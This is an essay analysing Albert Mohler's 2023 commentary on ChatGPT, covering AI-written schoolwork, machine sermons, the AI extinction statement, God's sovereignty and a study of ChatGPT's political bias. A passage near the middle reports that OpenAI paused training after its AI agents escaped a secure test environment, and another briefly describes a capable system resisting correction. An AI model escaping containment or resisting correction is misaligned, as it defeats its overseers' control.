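# Albert Mohler on ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

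## ChatGPT's arrival and the question of authorship, November 2022 to April 2023

R. Albert Mohler Jr. is an American evangelical theologian. Since 1993 he has been president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, which trains pastors for the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. On his weekday podcast, The Briefing, he comments on the news "from a Christian worldview", the programme's standing phrase. His second podcast, Thinking in Public, features long interviews with authors and scholars. In *Identity Politics and the Spirit of the Age*, Mohler (2021) introduced it as "intelligent conversation about frontline theological and cultural issues".

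Judging by the letters Mohler reads out, families listen to The Briefing together. On 28 April 2023, Mohler (2023) took questions from a 13-year-old in California who listens with his mother, a college student frightened about her future, and a mother worried about her son's schoolwork. He said he gives some preference to young people's questions. His first substantial comment on AI-written work came in reply to the mother worried about schoolwork. It was a few minutes of advice to a parent at the end of a programme that had begun with Pearl Harbor and the Nuremberg trials, so it would be unfair to read it as a finished position paper.

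The software behind the worry was ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI had released five months earlier, on 30 November 2022. It is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. OpenAI's engineers gave the model an enormous quantity of human writing and had it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusted the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model trained only this way will continue a text but won't reliably answer a question, so OpenAI trained it further on sample answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the model's own answers.

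To produce an essay, the program uses the student's request to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, perhaps a thousand times, until it reaches a token that marks the end. It does not retrieve an existing essay. The picking involves some chance, so the same request gives a different paper each time, and a teacher who searches for copied passages will usually find none. No step checks whether a sentence is true, so early versions made mistakes in a confident tone and invented references.

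Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Kahn (2022), in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?*, called the program "shockingly good at mimicking human writing" and asked whether the college essay would survive. *On ChatGPT*, a University of Chicago Divinity School letter to students, cited a study in which thirty percent of college students had used it for their papers by January. Religion News Service's *Christian educators* (2023) compared ChatGPT to an "essay fairy" that writes a composition on *King Lear* in about twenty seconds, and told teachers not to be afraid of it. That same week, Roach (2023), in *AI writing software raises concerns and possibilities, Baptist ethicists say*, reported on the debate among Mohler's fellow Baptists.

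Mohler's own commentary seems to start later, though he may well have mentioned ChatGPT in passing over the winter. The earliest Briefing on AI-written work that a search found is from 28 April. In it, he talks about "artificial intelligence" but never mentions ChatGPT.

On 12 April, in *The New Religion of Artificial Intelligence and Its Threat to Human Dignity*, Mohler (2023) interviewed the literary critic Adam Kirsch about the philosophical and religious presuppositions of AI. The title suggests that Mohler was wary of AI. Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* had described two movements without arguing for or against them. As he explained to Anderson (2023) that January, antihumanism holds that the Earth would be better off without people, while transhumanism seeks to replace *Homo sapiens* with something more capable, perhaps artificial minds.

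### The answer to a mother and her son

The mother wrote that she and her son had come across websites that generate a whole research paper once the user enters some sources. Her son thought this seemed wrong but also very complicated, and they wanted Mohler's opinion.

Mohler agreed with both halves of that reaction. He said the wrong lies in "thinking that somehow you've accomplished something academically" when a machine wrote the paper. Every college, seminary, university and teacher, he said, would face this problem and have to find a way around it. He guessed they would go "back to the future", to tests in which students have to use their own intelligence. He could see a time when the biggest tests and projects would consist of a professor looking a student in the face and saying "Tell me what you know about this". He also expected a return to pen and paper, with students sitting at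 a desk and writing out their answers on a blank sheet.

Mohler then explained why the effort was worthwhile. He thought nobody wants to live in a world where air traffic controllers qualified because an automated intelligence passed the test for them. He didn't want that for a surgeon, a doctor or an architect, or for the most important issues of life. "Certainly, we don't want a pastor by artificial ...", he added. He ended by praising the mother and son for thinking aloud together about the matter. He said Christians would have to think "fast and hard" to keep up with technology, "knowing that ultimately our commitment is to truth".

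Mohler's answer leaves out some things one might expect from a seminary president. He doesn't use the words "cheating" or "plagiarism", and he cites no honour code or commandment against false witness. He also doesn't appeal to the image of God, the teaching that God made human beings alone in his likeness, which enters his commentary in June. A person with no religious belief could accept nearly everything in the answer up to the mention of the pastor.

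### Credit and competence

The answer runs together two arguments that are worth pulling apart, because they don't condemn the same things.

One argument concerns credit. A student who hands in a paper under his own name implies that he did the work, so if a program did it, he has misled his teacher. Mohler's actual words are a little weaker. He says it is wrong for the student to believe he has achieved something, which sounds more like self-deception than lying. But the lie to the teacher follows easily enough, and Mohler's closing line about truth fits this argument better than it fits anything else he said. The argument holds whatever the subject, so a machine-written paper on a topic of no use to anyone is as false a claim as one on heart surgery. It no longer applies if the student discloses that ChatGPT wrote the paper. He presumably still gets no marks, but because he has shown no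 work, not because he was dishonest.

The other argument concerns competence and rests mostly on the example of the air traffic controller. A passenger needs a controller who can keep two aircraft apart. His honesty with his instructors matters to her only if it affects that ability. Disclosure would not help her, because a controller who admits that software passed his test still can't do the job.

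This second argument is only as strong as the link between the assignment and the work it prepares someone for. Mohler's examples are mostly tests that certify people for dangerous jobs, while the mother had asked about a research paper. An architect who once had a chatbot write a school essay on the Civil War may still design safe buildings. Mohler needs a further premise to apply the surgeon example to the boy's homework, perhaps that people learn a subject thoroughly by writing papers, or that someone who dodges small work will go on to dodge large work. Both seem plausible to varying degrees, but he states neither.

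Mohler doesn't address the objection that surgeons and architects already use software all day, so there is little reason to examine them without it. Probably the best reply is that somebody has to notice when the software is wrong, and a person who never learned the subject can't. This was easy to illustrate in April 2023, when ChatGPT made many mistakes. The competence argument weakens as the programs improve, at least for routine work, but the argument from credit does not, because a false claim of authorship is still false however well the program writes.

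### Partial help

The mother and Mohler mentioned only whole papers. Much of what students might want from a chatbot is smaller, such as an outline, a smoother paragraph, or a grammar check, and the two arguments lead to different conclusions about those uses.

If the problem is credit, it matters what the student lets the teacher believe. Few history teachers give marks for spelling, so a student who uses a spell-checker misleads no one. But if the teacher gives marks for the structure of the argument, a student who uses an outline from ChatGPT falsely claims credit for it, even if the student wrote every sentence of the paper. The student can avoid this by getting permission or acknowledging the help.

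If the concern is competence, what matters is which part of the work teaches the student, not whether AI was allowed. Having a machine write the outline is a bigger problem than it looks, because most of the thinking in a research paper goes into deciding what the question is, what evidence bears on it and in what order to take it. A student who fills in a machine's outline may write every word and still skip the most useful part of the work. Having a machine edit a finished draft is less of a problem, except in a course meant to teach writing.

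Other writers were stricter. A February 2023 blog post on ChatGPT and coursework, *Collections* (2023), held that a student who has a chatbot write any part of an assignment has received unauthorised help, which virtually all university honour codes forbid. That rule is easy to apply, but a teacher can lift it by authorising the help, and it doesn't address whether she should. The post also judged ChatGPT basically useless for college assignments, which is not true of its successors. Griffin Gulledge, a pastor in Georgia, told Illinois Baptist that ChatGPT can be a good research aid, but that using it to ghostwrite a sermon is no more ethical than passing off another person's. His rule, which would also apply in the classroom, again rests on the argument from credit. It allows research and rules out ghostwriting, but doesn't settle whether a chatbot may write the outline.

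### The forecast about examinations

Mohler's remedy is much better at testing competence than at establishing who deserves credit. An oral examination shows what a student knows but not who wrote the paper, because a student who had ChatGPT write it and then studied the result carefully could answer every question about it. That would be fine for the air traffic controller. Writing with pen and paper in a supervised room also settles authorship, at least for whatever the student writes there. Either method makes partial help much less contentious, since a student could practise outlines with a chatbot all week as long as he could manage without it on the day.

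Oral and handwritten exams have considerable drawbacks, which Mohler doesn't discuss. Forty oral exams of half an hour each take twenty hours of a professor's time, before any discussion of the marks. The examiner can't mark blind, and a shy student may know more than he can say to someone's face. Handwritten exams favour quick students and those with good memories. More importantly, nobody can write a research paper in two hours at a desk. The assignment the mother asked about takes weeks of finding sources, reading them and changing one's mind, and a supervised exam replaces that exercise without protecting it. Mohler did say that he had the biggest "academic projects" in mind as well as tests. The traditional doctoral defence would suit him, since a candidate writes something long in private and then answers questions about it aloud. It keeps the paper, but it is about the most time-consuming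 form of examination.

The forecast is vague. "I can see a time when" gives no date or share of courses, so it would fit both a few departments reviving oral exams and a wholesale change in how colleges test students. Judging it would require counts of how courses tested their students in 2025 and 2026, because a few striking cases for or against it wouldn't be enough.

### The pastor

The pastor differs from the others in Mohler's list because a poor sermon doesn't physically endanger anyone. The phrase "a pastor by artificial intelligence" could mean a man who got through seminary by having software write his papers, as with the surgeon, or it could mean software in the pulpit. Mohler says "certainly" but gives no reason. Two men close to his circles had already given different reasons.

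That winter Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in the Hamptons, had ChatGPT write a thousand-word sermon on the week's Torah reading, delivered it, and then asked his congregation to guess the author. Crary (2023), in *ChatGPT is coming for religion*, reports that the worshippers were stumped, but Moore (2023), in *AI Might Teach, But It Can't Preach*, reports that they named Jonathan Sacks, perhaps the most renowned Jewish preacher of recent decades. When Franklin revealed the answer, several people applauded, and he told them he was "deathly afraid".

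Hershael York, a pastor in Kentucky, is dean of the school of theology at Mohler's seminary and teaches preaching there. He told Crary that the chatbot's work "lacks a soul" and that he didn't know how else to say it. He thought lazy pastors might be tempted to use it, but not those who love preaching and their people. Some of the greatest sermons have anguish in them, he said, and a machine can imitate that "to some level". But he didn't believe it could ever convey grief as a human being does, because the grief in great preachers comes from deep within.

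This could be a claim that listeners will miss something, or that the sermon lacks something whether they notice or not. The applause in the Hamptons is some evidence against the first reading. So is the response of Todd Brewer, a New Testament scholar who asked ChatGPT for a Christmas sermon and told his readers that it was better than several he had heard, though he too found no human warmth in it. Neither case proves much. Franklin's congregation knew him as their rabbi, and any warmth they felt may have come from him. But with the phrase "to some level", York predicts that imitation will reach a limit, and predictions of that kind already had a poor record by 2023.

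Russell Moore, who had run the Southern Baptists' public policy arm and by then edited the magazine *Christianity Today*, was by contrast willing to suppose that a chatbot could write orthodox, biblically sound and well-argued sermons every week, tailored to a denomination and its preferred translation of the Bible. He set aside both the technology's abilities and the ethics of church leadership, and asked what preaching is. His answer comes from Paul's second letter to the Corinthians, where Paul calls himself and his companions ambassadors through whom God makes his appeal. On this view, a sermon is news that must be brought by a fellow sinner who has wrestled with the text. Moore compares the congregation to the parents of a missing soldier, waiting for the officer at the door to tell them about their child. He says the wording matters to a degree, but such a message shouldn't come by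 text or email.

This position is stronger than York's because better software would not weaken it. It also goes further than Mohler's argument about competence, since a machine that knew everything a pastor ought to know would still be the wrong messenger. But it has no appeal for people who don't share the theology. It plainly rules out a robot preacher, but it applies much less well to the likelier case of a tired pastor who reads out what ChatGPT wrote on Saturday night, because the messenger is still human. Jason Thacker, who worked on technology ethics for the agency Moore used to lead, had that pastor in mind when he told Crary that overworked ministers might "start passing ideas off as their own", which is again the argument about credit.

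Moore could reply that the tired pastor hasn't grappled with the text. That seems right if the pastor merely reads the sermon out, but it is less clear if he builds a sermon on a borrowed outline. When Moore was about twelve and told his pastor that he might have a calling, the pastor scheduled him to preach in three weeks and gave him a book of "sermon starters", with outlines of biblical texts and possible applications. Moore says the sermon was awful, but he remembers the episode with gratitude.

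## The extinction warning of June 2023

Five weeks after he advised the mother about her son's research paper, Mohler (2023) devoted the whole of The Briefing on 1 June to artificial intelligence. He discussed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had published two days earlier. The center wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

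More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun of Meta for work on neural networks. LeCun did not sign, and neither did any other leader at Meta, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

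The sentence is short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about what might go wrong and what to do about it. A list of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. The signatories therefore agreed on a priority but did not endorse any policy.

### The builders' warning

Mohler read long stretches of Roose's article aloud. He was struck by "a basic incongruity in moral terms", since the people warning that AI might end the human race were the people building it. He said he wasn't making light of the warning, and he accepted that the signatories were leaders in their field. He called the episode "a parable of humanity". People have always made mischief, he said, and technology has multiplied it, from spears to explosives to thermonuclear missiles. He wondered whether humanity would eventually turn such weapons on all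 of us.

He also quoted Roose's remark that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen", and asked whether they didn't know or didn't want to tell. Roose had meant researchers in general, and disruption to society rather than extinction, but Mohler took the remark as a summary of the statement. Hendrycks's account of the drafting suggests the more innocent answer that the signatories had different explanations and agreed only on how bad the result could be.

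Still, Mohler's complaint was fair, since people warned of extinction can reasonably ask how it would happen. Researchers in 2023 mostly had two routes in mind. People might use AI to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus, or a system more capable than its developers might pursue an aim they never intended and resist their attempts to correct it. Mohler mentioned only a version of the second, that AI "could turn against the humans", and called it a very old scenario.

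### The atomic bomb and technological determinism

Mohler saw technological determinism behind the whole debate, which he defined as the argument that "technology will win in the end", so somebody will build whatever people can build. His example was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists reasoned that someone would soon have the weapon, so it had better be the side of freedom and democracy. Mohler said people at the time considered this argument legitimate, and that everyone should now be "extremely thankful" that the Allies got the bomb and the Nazis did not.

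The physicists' argument differs somewhat from determinism, the view that the bomb will come whatever anyone decides, because they were making a prediction about one rival that evidence could overturn. Germany never came close, which Mohler attributes to its own stupidity, including its racism against Jewish physicists. Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Mohler could have used this against the AI companies, as an example of a race that continued after the argument for it no longer held.

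Mohler dismissed the comparison on other grounds, saying that the race this time was against "another private venture firm" and not Nazi Germany. That seems too quick, given what he had just said about China. He had argued that moral arguments of this kind arise in the West, where people are free to make them, and that nobody in Communist China has that freedom. If an unfree China is a competitor, an OpenAI executive can make almost the same argument as the physicists. His claim that such arguments arise in the West also needs qualifying. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists signatories from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though a few signatures on an American website are hardly a free public debate.

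Hendrycks used the same history for another purpose. He pointed out in the press release that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and asked for the same effort on AI. This history is better evidence against determinism than anything in Mohler's programme, because several countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them.

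### The playground and the charge of bad faith

Mohler then asked his listeners to imagine being in charge of a playground. Some of the children, perhaps 350 of them with a signed statement, confess that they have started something they can't finish and say, "Save us from ourselves". The adults would step in with rules and authority. But Mohler found the actual appeal to the government "basically disingenuous". In his view, the people telling the government to stop them, or to "at least put a moratorium on this", were the same people who said they would continue because otherwise someone else might.

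The people who signed the extinction warning were mostly not those who had called for a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The letter had more than 27,000 signatories by early May, but few came from the leading laboratories, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are not among the prominent signatories it lists. Roose distinguished the two documents in the article Mohler was reading from. Mohler himself had earlier listed a moratorium as one of several separate proposals, but by the time he brought up the playground, he had conflated them.

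Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed both the pause letter and the extinction warning, but they were professors, not heads of companies in the race. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed both. The charge fits Elon Musk better than anyone Mohler had in mind, since Musk signed the pause letter in March and launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

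The three chief executives wanted regulation but kept building. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both go slowly rather than both race. Each may still do better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other slows down, racing puts a company ahead, and if the other races, slowing down gives away the lead. So both race, and neither gets the outcome it wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and one way out is a rule that binds both companies. A company in this position can ask for the rule and keep racing until it comes without being hypocritical.

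The executives had asked for rules of this kind. Roose reports that a week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Altman also supported government licences for makers of the largest models. A sceptic can answer that licences burden small newcomers more than OpenAI, which is a reason to read the proposals carefully but doesn't show that Altman's fear was fake. Mohler's analogy helps the signatories a little, because a child who fetches a teacher while the game continues isn't lying about the danger.

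This reply answers only the charge of dishonesty. A shopkeeper does little harm by opening on a Sunday, but a company that joins a race towards something it thinks could kill everyone speeds up the race. To justify joining, it must also argue that its participation makes things safer, perhaps because it is more careful than whoever would take its place. That is close to the Manhattan Project argument. So Mohler's complaint about incongruity is much stronger than his complaint about sincerity.

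In 2026 OpenAI did slow down on its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company wrote that the accompanying security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused again in September, after its agents escaped a secure test environment. The pauses weaken any claim that a laboratory cannot stop alone, and they are some evidence that OpenAI's leaders meant what they said.

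But they were short and followed security failures at OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if necessary. They were still arguing for common rules three years after the statement.

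### Page A6 and earlier false alarms

Mohler had opened the programme by asking whether people who really believed in imminent extinction would put the story on page six. The print edition of The Wall Street Journal had run it on page A6, below the fold, three pages after a report that California might ban some food additives. "Skittles made page three, human extinction made page six", he said.

The joke is good, but the evidence behind it is thin. Mohler also told his listeners that The New York Times ran the story on its front page above the fold, and that National Public Radio led its website with it for a while. Editors rank stories by newsworthiness, and a one-sentence statement with no new findings is modest news even if it is true. The Journal's placement of the story suggests at most that its editors weren't alarmed, and it has no bearing on whether they should have been.

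He closed by recalling earlier fears. When he was young, people talked about *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, two 1964 films about nuclear war. Then they feared a population explosion, but he said the real problem had turned out to be the opposite, too few babies. He thought many claims about climate change followed a similar pattern.

Mohler's best example of a false alarm is overpopulation. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale never came, and birth rates fell. Nuclear weapons are a poor example, because they still exist and could still kill an enormous number of people. Arms control has probably helped prevent that, and a warning that people heed can look false afterwards. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any surviving civilisation will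 have seen only false alarms, even if the risk was considerable. Mohler allowed that there were "no doubt real issues here". He didn't rely heavily on the record of past warnings, and his confidence came from theology.

### The argument from God's sovereignty

With its missing step filled in, Mohler's central argument runs as follows:

1. God rules everything he created, now as much as at the creation.
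2. History will therefore unfold exactly as God decrees and as he has revealed in scripture.
3. Scripture reveals a future in which AI does not wipe out the human race.
4. So AI will not wipe out the human race.

Mohler states the first, second and fourth steps and leaves his listeners to supply the third. The argument depends mainly on that step, because the first two are equally consistent with God having decreed that AI should end humanity. The usual support for it is the Christian belief, stated in the creeds, that Christ will return to judge "the living and the dead", which means some people must still be alive.

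Mohler adds that people can do "vast damage" to the planet and to themselves. He says God made them stewards of creation, including human life, and that they will answer to God for the technologies they create and how they use them.

The argument rules out very little. A disaster that killed 99 percent of eight billion people would leave eighty million, which is plenty for the third premise. The argument also doesn't exclude a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential. Mohler explained "existential threat" as a threat to humanity's existence, so his argument addresses only extinction. Scripture itself allows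 for terrible events. In Matthew 24, Jesus describes suffering so severe that nobody would survive it if God did not cut it short.

Mohler's disagreement with the signatories is smaller in practice than it sounds. Most measures that would lower the risk of extinction would also lower the risk of the disasters he thinks possible, and he could have signed the same sentence with "catastrophe" in place of "extinction". The disagreement matters more to people who think extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills 99 percent of people, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. That argument gives Mohler no extra reason to worry if God has guaranteed that humanity won't go extinct.

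Mohler's emphasis on stewardship is meant to keep such a guarantee from encouraging people to sit back. Acts 27 is a good example of how the two fit together. An angel promises Paul that everyone on his storm-struck ship will live, yet Paul still warns that they will die if the sailors abandon it, because the promise depended on the sailors doing their job. In the same way, God could keep humanity alive through the work of careful engineers and regulators.

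Some Christians doubt the guarantee. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future* is by a Catholic priest with a background in electronic engineering, who was working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University. He disputes the same premise, though he wasn't responding to Mohler. He argues that trust in providence was enough for most of history, when no generation could do much to humanity's long-term prospects, but that the atomic bomb changed this. Just as a believer can fail in the vocation God gave him, he reasons, humanity might fail by destroying itself. He follows theologians who hold that the date of Christ's return depends partly on what people do, and notes that the early Christian writer Tertullian prayed for its delay. He rejects the idea that God would bring history to its appointed end just in time to rescue people from a man-made calamity.

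A commenter who had left the Catholic Church raised a serious objection. The Bible openly teaches that some individuals will be lost, so theologians have had to explain how that fits with providence. But it does not teach that humanity might die out before Christ returns, and seems to teach the opposite. For a Southern Baptist, who gives scripture the final word, this objection is probably decisive, so Mohler's premise stands. But the priest is right that trust in providence can't replace precautions, and Mohler agrees.

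### A dog in the sun

Mohler also objected to the word "intelligence". He said that dogs can be incredibly smart and can smell many things that people can't, but that human intelligence is "a different category" because God made human beings in his image. A dog may lie in the sunlight because it is warm, "but the dog does not thank God" for a world with a sun in it. People, he added, can also analyse, form concepts, know themselves, and imagine what might have been.

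Several of Mohler's marks of humanity separate people from dogs but don't clearly separate them from software. A dog feels the warmth but can't compose a prayer of thanks. ChatGPT could compose one in seconds, though as far as anyone could tell in 2023 it felt nothing. It could also answer questions about what might have been, sometimes quite well. Knowing God is the one mark that better programming wouldn't obviously give to software, but no test could measure it.

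In June, Mohler was less sure that people and machines differ in kind than the word "category" suggests. He said that computers process but do not think, then added "or at least we thought they weren't thinking". He also described artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at most tasks, as "far closer to human intelligence". That description puts people and machines on one scale, which is hard to reconcile with a difference in kind.

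By November 2023 his wording had hardened to "definitional threat", which suggests that he worried about what AI would do to the meaning of being human. In a 2024 *Q & A* with Decision, the Billy Graham Evangelistic Association's magazine, he distinguished "the manipulation and analysis of data" from intelligence. He conceded that AI might mimic human intelligence on many tasks, with computations "beyond our imagination", but he would not accept that "whatever this is" counts as intelligence in the human sense. He now said that moral knowledge, the knowledge of God and the ability to worship set human beings apart.

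This position is better than the one he took in June because it no longer depends on what computers can't do. When the interviewer asked how AI might be an existential threat, Mohler kept the term but applied it to lost jobs and a transhumanist society, and never mentioned extinction.

Other evangelicals have warned against resting human dignity on ability. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, compares this to the nineteenth-century "God of the gaps" argument, in which some theologians looked for God in whatever science couldn't yet explain and had to retreat as science explained more. Christianity Today argues from the Bible that intelligence was never exclusive to human beings, since the serpent in Eden was cunning. The magazine adds that in the New Testament the image of God is a person, Jesus Christ. Mohler's emphasis on worship in 2024 is compatible with this, but his list of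 mental abilities in June 2023 is open to both objections.

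## Knowledge, bias and regulation, September to November 2023

On 1 September 2023, Mohler (2023) called artificial intelligence a modern Pandora's box. Its developers were asking governments to regulate it, and he thought the Bible could explain why this regulation would be difficult. He based his explanation on what he calls the morality of knowledge, the idea that knowing something is never morally neutral.

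### The morality of knowledge

Mohler argues from Genesis that some knowledge harms whoever has it. God forbids Adam and Eve to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and Mohler says that when they ate, they "saw what they were not supposed to see". This is his interpretation, since the text says only that they knew they were naked. He thinks the harm is hard to reverse because "once we see something, we cannot unsee it", and gives pornography, gossip and lies as examples. Someone who hears a false rumour about a neighbour may still half-suspect him long after learning the truth.

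He then said it is "not a neutral fact" that two plus two equals four, and that a person who insists on another answer against all the evidence is "unraveling the entire cosmos". He joked that this gave parents a new moral perspective on their child's maths test.

The reasoning seems to be that God made an orderly world, that arithmetic belongs to its order, and that sin undoes what God has made. A lie about a sum is then a small act of the same kind as adultery or murder. A child who writes "five" by mistake has done nothing wrong, because Mohler condemns only someone who insists on the wrong answer. The argument depends mostly on that condition, since anyone can agree that it is wrong to deny what you know to be true, whether or not they accept the theology. The theology adds a reason to care about lies that hurt nobody, but it doesn't show that the sum itself, rather than lying about it,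 is a moral matter.

Mohler's practical point was that one country can agree to keep a technology it knows how to build within moral bounds, while another with the same knowledge ignores them. His example was nuclear weapons. He said North Korea, Russia and China don't accept the rules, or at least not other countries' reading of them, and that North Korea tests its weapons openly because it wants everyone to know what it can do.

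This is true, but it shows that rules are incomplete rather than useless. The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, yet only nine countries have them, partly because governments control enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can watch for. The most capable AI systems similarly need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Mohler's argument is much stronger once a company publishes a finished model for anyone to download, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and nobody can recall the copies.

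### The East Anglia study

Mohler next turned to a Washington Post report that ChatGPT had a liberal bias, based on a study led from the University of East Anglia. In that study, *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire on economic and social views. For each statement, ChatGPT had to choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", which the researchers scored from 0 to 3. They collected its default answers and its answers in the role of an average Democrat and an average Republican. Because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, they repeated the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and averaged the results.

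If ChatGPT leaned neither way, they reasoned, its default answers should match neither role. They fitted a straight line across the 62 statements:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × answer in the role + error

Because both sets of answers are on a common scale, β₁ is a correlation. A value of 1 means that the default answers rise and fall exactly with the role's answers, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions.

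ChatGPT's default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those it gave as a Democrat and −0.12 with those it gave as a Republican, the latter too weak to distinguish from zero. With a radical Republican the correlation was −0.86. The default answers also closely matched those of a supporter of Lula in Brazil (0.97) and of the Labour Party in Britain (0.98). As a check, the researchers had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral questions, and its default answers to those agreed strongly with both American roles.

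The study surveyed no actual Democrats or Republicans, so it compared ChatGPT's answers with its own portrayal of each party. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, soon pointed out that the researchers had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. The University of East Anglia said the research used version 3.5. Both may be right, because OpenAI applied the label GPT-3.5 to a family of models that included text-davinci-003.

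Narayanan and Kapoor put the same statements to ChatGPT itself. The GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 of the 62, and the free version declined on 33. When the researchers made the two versions pick from a list of options, both answered directly about 80 percent of the time. The researchers doubted that such answers mattered much, because people rarely talk to a chatbot that way.

Colin Fraser found a worse problem with the researchers' prompt, which asked for the model's own choice, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's, all in one list. When he swapped the two parties, the model's own choices agreed with the Republican's most of the time. If he is right, the 0.96 reflects the order of the list more than politics, and repeating the prompt a hundred times can't remove the error because every repetition contains it.

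Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that ChatGPT might well express liberal views, but that this study provided little evidence of it. TechSpot's *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses* carried a correction by 20 August, twelve days before Mohler's programme. Mohler mentioned none of this, but he may not have known about it, because he was relying on the Post, whose story included no comment from independent researchers.

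Even so, he was probably right about the direction of the bias. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a January 2023 paper in which researchers in Munich and Hamburg found that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2025) found that ChatGPT's values differed from the average American's, and that its text and images showed political leanings that varied in strength and direction by theme. According to the University of East Anglia, ChatGPT often declined to engage with mainstream conservative viewpoints while readily producing left-leaning content. In October 2025, Mohler (2025) read out a New York Times report that researchers had found a left bias in most major chatbots.

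### Sin, bias and scripture

Mohler wasn't surprised by the study. He said that human beings take their sin wherever they go, including online, and that a program trained on text from the open internet will pick it up. Much of this is uncontroversial if "sin" is read as "faults". Duc Pham, an engineer at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that the bias reflected possible bias in the training data. He warned that later studies might find ChatGPT racist or homophobic as well.

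But in Mohler's theology everyone is a sinner, conservatives included, so sin can explain why chatbots have faults but not why they lean left. Some liberal answers also aren't sins, even by his standards. For example, one of the 62 statements is "the freer the market, the freer the people", and Christians who agree about scripture disagree about that.

His argument also depends on a premise about whose writing or judgement went into the program. In 2023 he said only that the people checking for bias mistook their own biases for neutrality. In 2025 he read out the Times' remark that researchers had struggled to explain the left bias, and answered that one only had to look at Silicon Valley and the people building the chatbots.

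That is plausible, but the same article offered another theory. AI companies encourage their chatbots to be kind and fair, and some researchers think this pushes the chatbots towards supporting minority groups and causes such as gay marriage. Mohler replied that Christians are for kindness and fairness too, and criticized the example of gay marriage. If the theory is right, some of the bias comes from an attempt to be good. Mohler could say that fallen people misjudge what kindness requires, but then sin could explain almost any result.

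His point about the checkers is better. Motoki and his co-authors assumed that an unbiased chatbot would match neither party, which is a poor test wherever one party has the facts right. Mohler has the advantage of caring about truth rather than the midpoint between the parties. He also jokingly began to exempt himself from bias, then said "I'm biased". His remedy is to admit bias and check one's thoughts against "the objective standard of the Word of God".

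But biased people also read the Bible. Mohler's own seminary is an example. A 2018 report that he commissioned documented how its founders owned slaves and defended slavery as consistent with scripture. Having an objective standard didn't stop them from reading their own interests into it. Mohler could fairly answer that later Southern Baptists used the same Bible to condemn the founders, which would have been harder if the standard had changed with each generation's opinions. So a fixed text may help people correct themselves eventually, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular reader has understood it correctly.

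Someone who doesn't accept scripture as a standard can still take Mohler's advice to admit bias and look for a check outside their own opinions. One such check is Fraser's swap, which a biased person can still carry out soundly because a Democrat and a Republican would get the same result. Another is comparing a chatbot's answers with surveys of real voters. These checks can show only how far the program leans and whether the measurement is sound, not who is right about abortion or taxes. Mohler also wants to know who is right, and readers outside his tradition have no agreed text to settle that.

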